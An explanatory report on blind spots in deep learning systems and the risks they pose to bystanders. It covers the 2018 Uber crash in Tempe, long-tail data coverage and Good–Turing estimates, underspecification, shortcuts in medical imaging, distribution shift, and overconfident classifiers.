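# Blind spots in deep learning systems and the risks they impose on third parties

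## What is a blind spot in a deep learning system, and who are the third parties?

A blind spot in a deep learning system is a kind of situation in which the system is systematically wrong and its designers do not know it. Deep learning is the method behind most current software that recognises images, transcribes speech or writes text. In deep learning, a training program derives the rules of a task from examples, instead of programmers writing them out. Hospitals use such systems on scans, police forces use them on photographs of faces, and car companies use them on data from cameras and laser scanners. Many of the people an error can hurt, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, did not build, buy or choose to use the system. These people are its third parties, or bystanders.

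### How a network learns, and what an average hides

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. To train one to tell dogs from cats, developers collect photographs and label each one with the right answer. The network turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for "dog" and a score for "cat". A formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the right answer, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. The program repeats this on batch after batch of photographs until the average loss over the collection stops falling. No one gives the network a definition of a dog, so the weights end up encoding whatever mixture of ears, colour and background reduced the average loss.

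The training distribution is the mix of situations the training examples came from, including how often each occurs. A situation that makes up a tenth of the examples supplies a tenth of the terms in the average loss. One that appears twice in a million examples supplies almost none, and one that never appears has no influence on the weights. The network will still return an answer for a situation it was never trained on, because it produces an output for any input of the right size.

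Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) give a small example in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Suppose that all the dogs in the training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may rely on it even though noses and whiskers would also have worked. Such a model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

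Developers also usually grade a trained network by an average, which can hide a total failure on a rare kind of input. If a system is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary inputs but always wrong on one kind that makes up one in a thousand, its accuracy is zero for the people who belong to that kind. Yet the failure lowers overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0, or 98.9 percent.

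Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, created such failures on purpose. They trained networks to detect squares in computer-drawn pictures, but mislabeled every training picture of a chosen kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. Across 100 variants of this setup, the networks reached about 99 percent accuracy on other pictures and close to zero on the mislabeled kinds. The researchers knew where to look for failures because they had planted the errors. They point out that with real photographs, nobody can list every meaningful subset of the data and check each one.

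### Blind spots, silent failures and other kinds of error

Plumb and colleagues define a blind spot as a coherent set of images on which a classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest. "Coherent" means that the images share a concept a person can understand, such as zebras with people beside them. Without this condition, any classifier that makes mistakes would have a blind spot, because the images it misclassifies could be grouped into a set with zero accuracy. A model that correctly classifies 90 percent of the images of zebras with people does not fail completely on that set, even though its accuracy on the other 10 percent alone is zero.

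Researchers often put a number on "significantly worse". *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a method for finding such groups, gives the traditional test. A slice (a subgroup of inputs that share a feature) counts as an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a preset threshold. *GH-ESD* criticises this test for forcing every input to be wholly in or wholly out of the group, and looks instead for error that rises steadily as the feature becomes more pronounced. That seems closer to how such failures look in practice, since conditions such as dusk set in gradually.

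These definitions concern only the model, but a blind spot also depends on what the developers have examined. When developers know that a model errs badly on a kind of case, they can warn users, restrict the system or add a safeguard. If they neglect to examine a kind of case on which the model happens to do well, nobody is harmed, though only by luck. The danger arises when the model errs on a kind of case the developers never examined. Searches still find such errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026), another method for finding error slices, recovered the failures that researchers already knew of in its test models and also found some that they did not.

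A blind spot tends to produce silent failures, which are wrong outputs that come with no error message, low confidence score or other warning. Lakkaraju and colleagues call errors made at low confidence "known unknowns" and errors made at high confidence "unknown unknowns". The error on the white dog is an unknown unknown, so a developer who reviewed only the model's low-confidence answers would miss it.

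*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) traces some of these failures to limits on what a system can represent. Its example is a driving program trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the program keeps driving when it should pull over, because its internal description of the street is the same whether or not an ambulance is there. More training in the same simulator would not help. The paper defines a simulator state as a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that maps onto it. This definition is deliberately asymmetric, so one bad outcome is enough to prove a blind spot but no number of good outcomes can rule one out.

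Blind spots differ from random error, deliberate attacks and misuse. Random errors, such as those caused by a blurred photograph or a burst of sensor noise, have no feature in common, whereas errors from a blind spot share one. The system will therefore fail on the next white dog as it did on the last. In a deliberate attack, somebody designs an input to cause the failure. Misuse is applying the system to a harmful end or outside the conditions its makers set. A blind spot can cause failures without ill will or rule-breaking, although an attacker who finds one can exploit it.

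### Who the third parties are

The California Supreme Court described the bystander's position in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (Peters, 1969). In 1962, a station wagon that Sandra Elmore and her husband had bought six weeks earlier swerved across the road and hit a stranger's car, and the evidence pointed to a drive shaft that had come loose. Peters reasoned for the court that buyers can at least inspect the goods and choose a reputable maker, whereas "the bystander ordinarily has no such opportunities". This description also fits people affected by deep learning systems that others buy. A hospital that buys a scan-reading program cannot learn much by inspecting the weights, but it can ask for test results, run a trial or refuse the purchase. The patient being scanned can do none of these things and may not know that the program exists.

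The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term differently in its risk management framework, where "third-party entities" are outside suppliers of data, models or services. NIST's *Appendix A* places bystanders in a wider group, "affected individuals", who need not interact with the system. Pedestrians, patients, suspects in a police search and owners of other computer systems all fit that description. In this report, third parties do not include employees who operate the system or customers who order a ride in a driverless taxi.

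### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. Its final account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the technical detail comes from a companion document, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

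The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was going about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. All of this was within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Uber had not restricted night driving. Herzberg was crossing from the median, 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk.

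The software predicted movement in three steps. It first sorted each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then gave the object a goal based on its class and location. The goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Finally, it combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. The software gave no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could project their path from their observed speed if it kept classing them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

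| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
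| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors therefore detected her more than five seconds before impact. Each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions from which to measure movement, so it predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted briefly, at 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, the software combined her short tracking history with the assumed goal of a vehicle or cyclist and predicted that she would travel up the next lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, but she was walking steadily across it from left to right. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

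At 1.2 seconds that plan was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In such a case the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at that point. Uber told the investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

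The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking within the software's limits could not prevent a collision by then, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to soften one, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Until then, the car had slowed only because its route called for a right turn at the next junction. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

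The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the one-second delay that retellings tend to dwell on. If braking can increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed somewhat but not prevented the collision.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which were separate from Uber's software and could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its brake active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. However,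 the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated maximum speed for pedestrians was 43 miles per hour, about as fast as the car was going. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the simulation's results some independent support, because a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

The other safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to check an automated system less when it is usually right. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's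 weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

### Learned faults and designed ones

Only part of this was a failure of learning. The NTSB describes the classifier's behavior but not its internals, though developers typically use trained networks to sort sensor readings into cars, people and bicycles. The unstable labels, and the fact that the classifier never settled on "pedestrian", were therefore failures of learned perception. Almost everything that made the unstable labels fatal was a human decision: to discard the object's history whenever its class changed, to treat unknown objects as stationary, to give pedestrians no goal of crossing between junctions, to delay braking, and to switch off Volvo's automatic braking.

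The investigators are unclear about why the system never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. Their account of the crash data says it was because she was away from a crosswalk, but their description of the software implies that it could class people as pedestrians anywhere and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. The second reading fits the stated rules better. If it is right, the crosswalk rule removed something that might have made up for the wrong labels, but did not cause them. A record of where the object had been might also have made up for them, because even an unidentified object gives fair grounds for slowing down when it has been tracked for four seconds moving sideways across two lanes.

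This was only partly a blind spot in the designers' sense, because people at Uber plainly knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its instructors used motorised dummies to rehearse such encounters with trainees. The NTSB treated the risk as one that Uber should have anticipated. But there is no sign that anyone foresaw the combination of a person with a bicycle and software that would keep changing her label and discard her tracking history each time. The failure was also fully silent. Connecticut Public (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that the self-driving system was "operating normally", with no faults or diagnostic messages.

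Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had restored the second employee it had removed from each car the previous autumn, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross between junctions, dropped the one-second delay and braked hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through a September 2018 version and reported that the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. That version contained all these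 software changes and others, so the replay cannot show which would have been enough.

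## How does training leave situations uncovered?

Uber's programmers wrote most of the rules behind the fatal crash in Tempe, but the unstable labels probably came from training. Training can leave situations uncovered in four ways. The data may contain few or no examples of a rare situation. They may fit several rules equally well, so that the rule the network learns depends on chance. They may contain a subgroup nobody labelled, or a feature that tends to appear alongside the real one and that the network learns instead. Finally, the world may change after developers collect the data, so that a year later the data no longer describe it well. More data of the same sort helps mainly with rare situations.

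### The long tail

Difficult scenes are rare in driving. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, for scenes such as construction zones, special vehicles, or animals and furniture on the road. Automated rules and an AI model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept some 30 percent of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

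Rare scenes are numerous because conditions can combine in many ways. A scene combines a type of road, weather, light, objects and behaviour. If six such factors could each take ten values, there would be a million combinations, and a million recorded scenes would contain an average of one example of each. In practice, most recordings show common combinations, and many other combinations are never recorded.

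Whether a scene counts as rare also depends on the dataset it is compared with. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of difficult scenes and compares it with an older one, nuScenes. It classes a scene as long-tail if it falls outside the most common 80 percent of scenes. Since 88 percent of nuScenes scenes were recorded by day, all night driving is long-tail. By that standard, the evening scene in Tempe would have been long-tail even without a person in the road.

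Developers cannot list the kinds of scene their data lack, but they can estimate how often such scenes will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Take a sample of n cases and count the kinds that appear in it exactly once. Call that count f₁. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

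To see why, we can remove one case at random from the sample, treat it as the next case from the world, and check whether its kind occurs among the rest. The kind is missing only if it appeared exactly once in the sample, which is true of f₁ of the n cases.

Suppose a developer has a million scenes, and 2,000 kinds of scene appear exactly once among them. The estimated share of new scenes whose kind is absent from the data is then 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2 percent. A fleet that encounters ten million scenes a day would encounter about 20,000 such scenes.

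With a sample that large, the estimate is fairly trustworthy. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at worst about 0.62 divided by the sample size. For a million scenes, the typical error is at most 0.08 percentage points. This guarantee covers absolute error. Proportional error is harder to control, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator keeps it small for every possible distribution. An estimate of one in a million therefore deserves much less trust than an estimate of 0.2 percent.

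Estimates of the chance of seeing something new are less reliable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The model gave six different answers, three of them only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 3/15, or 20 percent, close to the true figure of 21 percent. But if one of those three answers had come up a second time in place of a more common one, the estimate would have dropped to 13 percent.

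The same count helps predict errors in language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing some does not help in guessing others. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model, which has only learned to reproduce the statistics of that text, to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The result does not apply to a model that later training has taught to answer "I don't know", and the researchers reject the common claim that such errors are inevitable for all language models.

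Current language models still miss many obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The leading models answered nearly everything in the two easiest tiers. In the most obscure tier they got about 22 to 28 percent right, and Li attributes part of that to guesses and to a few questions that were too easy. Among models with published sizes, overall scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

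Models do cover more obscure facts as they grow. Li describes asking successive models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges, and by April 2026 several models could list real challenges from several years. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, similarly finds that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. Li's scores indicate how large the gap is but not how dangerous it is, because many of the questions concern trivia such as the year a museum opened.

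### Blind-spot mass

A kind of situation with one or two examples may be almost as badly covered as one with none. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the Good–Turing idea to everything that falls short of a chosen number of examples, τ:

B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over every kind x that has fewer than τ examples

Here P(x) is the share of situations encountered in use that are of kind x. With τ set to 1, B is the share of situations whose kind never appeared in training. Setting τ to 5 adds the kinds with one to four training examples. The researchers also propose a weighted version that counts some situations more heavily than others. In their example of a wearable sensor, a fall has a weight of 1 and climbing stairs has a weight of 0.6. A developer could give more weight to situations that endanger bystanders.

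They connect this measure to accuracy with a simple equation:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on thinly covered kinds

If B, the share of cases that are of thinly covered kinds, is 10 percent, and a system is right 98 percent of the time on well-covered kinds and 60 percent on the others, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 94.2 percent. Pal and colleagues call this a "coverage-imposed ceiling" on accuracy. But the formula is an identity that holds for any division of cases into two groups, so it implies a ceiling only if one also assumes that the system does badly on the thinly covered kinds.

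The main result is that B(5) is 94.9 percent in two unrelated datasets. One contains 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and falling. The other contains 275 hospital admissions, sorted by main diagnosis. Taken at face value, this means that almost all the cases such systems handle in use are of a kind with fewer than five examples.

The 95 percent figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the situations. The paper gives counts for five of the wrist-sensor activities, which have between 122 and 307 recordings each, far above a threshold of five. The figure reaches 95 percent only after the researchers split the activities by small differences in tilt and intensity of movement. When they divided a public dataset of the same type into 14 kinds, then 44, then 78, the blind-spot mass rose although the recordings stayed the same. They reply,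 in effect, that real situations vary even more finely, so a coarse division understates the problem. But taken to its limit, that argument makes every recording unique and B equal to 100 percent for any dataset, including those behind systems that work well. A useful division has to follow differences that affect the system's answers, and the formula gives no way to find them.

The samples are also very small. With 275 admissions, a figure of 0.949 leaves only 14 in well-covered diagnoses. Each such diagnosis needs at least five admissions, so there can be at most two. Nearly any detailed classification of so few patients would put most of them in categories with few cases, and the match between the two datasets to three decimal places is weak evidence of a general law.

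Despite the paper's title, its results use each kind's share of the sample as P(x), not the Good–Turing estimate. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, this method gives no probability to kinds missing from the sample. B(1) is therefore always zero, and the 95 percent figure for the chosen division is, if anything, too low.

The most serious objection to blind-spot mass is that a system may still handle a kind of situation that its training data covers thinly. A network that has learned to recognise walking with the wrist tilted at 20 and at 40 degrees will probably manage at 30. Birthdays are the opposite case, because knowing one person's birthday does not help a system predict another's. Most situations on a road or in a hospital lie between these two cases, and counting examples does not show where. Pal and colleagues report no classifier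 for the hospital data, so their study cannot show that rare diagnoses produced more errors. Blind-spot mass seems more useful for deciding which situations to collect data on next than for estimating how often a system will fail.

### Underspecification

Even plentiful data may not determine what a network learns. In the example of the black dogs and the white or brown cats, a rule about colour and a rule about noses would both fit every training photograph. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes the standard case that this happens throughout the field. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that developers set aside for testing. Similarly, two equations in three unknowns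 usually have infinitely many solutions, and the equations alone give no reason to prefer one.

Which model training produces can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes details such as the network's starting weights. In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. They compared the copies on ordinary test photographs, on artificially damaged versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

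| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in their scores was more than twenty times as wide, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. But on ObjectNet, the copies differed only slightly more than on ordinary photographs.

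The same paper includes a medical example that is closer to real use. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in variation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

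Underspecification gives each copy of a model its own faults, whereas misleading training data should give every copy the same one. A developer who retrains a model on the same data with the same code may therefore remove one blind spot and create another without changing the test score. A hospital that carefully checked last year's version knows less about this year's than it might assume from the matching scores.

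Using a larger model does not obviously solve this problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images. These copies were far more accurate on pixelated images, averaging 55.5 percent, but their accuracy still varied about nine times as much on those images as on ordinary photographs.

Li provides indirect evidence of underspecification in recent language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored within about four percentage points of one another. Yet when two consecutive versions in the GPT-5 series both got an obscure fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer less than 10 percent of the time. This fits the pattern of models with similar scores behaving differently, but it is not a clean test because OpenAI may have changed the data and methods between versions.

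### Hidden subgroups and shortcuts

A label such as "fracture" covers cases that look quite different from one another. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when developers label only the broad class. One network detected 98.1 percent of the hip fractures in its test set, but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones and 91.1 percent of a less common type.

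Their best-known result concerns pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

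The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumothorax a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Drains were present in 80 percent of the pneumothorax scans in the test set, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases.

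The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the network to detect. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so the network was partly detecting a diagnosis that had already been made. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most needed it, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill while a treated one is usually harmless.

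A shortcut can also look like a different problem. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced the share of scans with drains and found that the difference was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent gap came from the drains. A developer who responded to the gap by adding more scans of women with the same mix of drains might have left the cause in place.

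Sometimes the misleading pattern is in the records. Crawford and Calo (*Nature*, 2016) describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but recommended sending those with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely showed them needing further care. The pattern the model found was real, but it reflected the treatment rather than the patients' underlying risk.

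More records from that hospital would have reinforced the error, and a test on held-out records would have counted it as correct, since they contained the same pattern. The account does not show that doctors followed the model's advice. The same problem could affect any method that learns from records of people who have already received treatment, not just deep learning.

Medical models that handle both images and text can miss every case of a condition. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five openly available models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They also missed another 432 cases, including the largest, in a second collection where radiologists had outlined each collapse by hand. A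 version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times the size found 19 of the first 432.

These results are weaker evidence that a good average can hide a gap than the paper's title implies. The two failing models scored 53 and 52 percent overall on a test where guessing earns 50, so their averages already showed the problem. MedGemma is the better example because it had the highest overall accuracy of the five models, 70 percent, yet found only 38 percent of the pneumothorax cases. It found 95 percent of the cases of atelectasis, another kind of lung collapse, but also wrongly flagged 68 percent of the scans without it.

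The chest drain does not explain the failure this time either. When asked about drains in 150 of the pneumothorax scans, Qwen2.5-VL reported one in just over half, but it reported no collapsed lungs. Kale and Bajwa also found that a simple classifier could detect pneumothorax from the failing models' internal values, so the models had some of the information but did not use it in their answers. Adding scans might not fix this unless the way training links the image to the answer also changes.

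Further training on medical data made a large difference for one model and none for another. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision both started from Qwen2.5-VL, but Lingshu found 67 percent of the cases and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none. The larger version of MedGemma did better than the smaller one, finding 57 percent. All of these are fairly small open models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may perform differently.

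### Distribution shift

Everything described so far could happen even if the world stayed the same, but changes in the world add to the problem. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that accuracy on a held-out test predicts accuracy in use only if the situations in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and often they do not. The risk is greater in more open settings. A cleaning robot in a flat cleans the same floors all year, while one in a park has to cope with changing weather and uneven ground.

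The simplest shift is a change in how often familiar situations occur. The system described earlier scored 98.9 percent overall but always failed on one kind of input, which made up one in a thousand. If that kind grows to one in twenty and accuracy on the rest stays at 99 percent, overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, even though the system is unchanged.

Good–Turing estimates have the same problem. The figure of 20,000 unfamiliar scenes a day holds only while the fleet drives in the conditions the million scenes came from. If a new type of vehicle appears on the streets, no count of rare scenes in the old data could have predicted it. Developers can prepare for some changes by testing on places they left out of training, as Xu and colleagues did by including several cities only in the test portion of their dataset. But such tests cover only the kinds of change somebody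 thought to include.

Equipment also changes, and the retina models behaved unpredictably with a new type of camera. People may not be able to see how images from different equipment differ. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle variations in how a machine captures an image can degrade a classifier's performance without triggering methods designed to flag unusual inputs. Hospitals do not usually record these variations in their clinical data, so sorting patients by age or sex would not expose them.

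Using a system for a new task can also change the distribution of its inputs, even if the scanner and the disease stay the same. Suppose a hospital used the pneumothorax network to screen emergency patients on arrival, before anyone had inserted a drain. Nearly every collapsed lung would then belong to the group on which the network did worst, so the hospital should expect an AUC closer to 0.77 than to the advertised 0.87.

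Language models face distribution shift when people ask questions unlike the training text, and their knowledge becomes outdated after training ends. Errors caused by shift can be hard to distinguish from errors caused by a model's own limitations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" when the correct answer is one. The question may have been unlike its training data. But DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so the researchers think the first model's limitations were probably the larger cause. Better methods can therefore fix some failures that look like permanent gaps in the data.

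Using a system can cause a shift. Asthma patients looked safe in the records because they had been treated in intensive care. If the hospital had followed the pneumonia model and stopped sending them there, more of them would have developed complications. The model would still have rated new asthma patients as low risk, because it had learned that pattern from the old records.

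## Why does nobody notice when the system is wrong?

If the hospital had followed the pneumonia model, its doctors would have seen a low risk score for each asthma patient, and it would have looked like any other low score. The software could still have caught the error by marking the score as doubtful, or a doctor could have caught it by reading the patient's history and overruling the score. Both safeguards often fail, and the first failure makes the second more likely, because people check a machine less when it seldom gives a warning.

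### Where a classifier's confidence comes from

The last step in most classifiers turns scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in a class = e^(its score) / the sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, its confidence in "dog" is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88 percent. If both scores were multiplied by five, to 10 and 0, the confidence would be 99.995 percent, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. The formula doesn't account for how closely the photograph resembles the training data, and it has no option for "neither", so the network divides 100 percent between dog and cat even when the picture shows an aeroplane.

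ReLU networks, a common type, can even become more confident as inputs get stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. An input that keeps moving away from the training data in one direction eventually enters a region that extends forever in that direction, where the gap between the leading scores grows steadily with distance. If the gap grows by 0.2 per step, it reaches 2 after ten steps and 10 after fifty, and confidence rises from 88 to 99.995 percent.

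The theorem holds for almost every direction under a mild technical condition, but it does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range. It is also several years old, and the same paper included a partial remedy of adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers to them. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

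X-rays from a different hospital are a milder and more realistic departure from the training data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. For pneumothorax, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.81 for one network and from 0.91 to 0.84 for the other. On a yes-or-no question, where 50 percent confidence is no better than a guess, the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 70 and 83 percent, depending on the network and the disease.

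Temperature scaling, a standard fix, made this worse. It divides every score by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. Both networks were slightly underconfident on the first hospital system's X-rays, so the best constants were between 0.75 and 0.82. Dividing by a number below one widens every gap between scores. Dividing a gap of 2 by 0.75 makes it 2.7, which raises confidence from 88 to 93.5 percent. On the second system's X-rays, average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease, to between 74 and 86 percent. The constants came from only 202 images, and another sample might have produced different ones. But a hospital without its own labelled scans cannot check whether a supplier's calibration holds there.

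Zhang and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that most influenced each answer. One network gave eight false alarms for pneumothorax with at least 90 percent confidence. In all eight, the heat map was concentrated on the upper right lung, as it was in most of the network's correct detections. Eight cases is a small sample, but a doctor who checked these heat maps would have found nothing odd.

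### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check of whether an input resembles the training data at all. A detector computes a number for each input and flags the input when that number crosses a threshold. Some detectors use the classifier's uncertainty, flagging inputs for which even the top class has a low percentage. Others measure how far the network's internal values for the input are from those for the training examples.

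Researchers score a detector by giving it a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and computing its AUC for telling them apart. A second measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass without a flag when the threshold is set to let 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to detectors based on uncertainty, using 14 image classifiers. On average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images passed. For a language classifier, the figure was above 90 percent on two unfamiliar collections of text.

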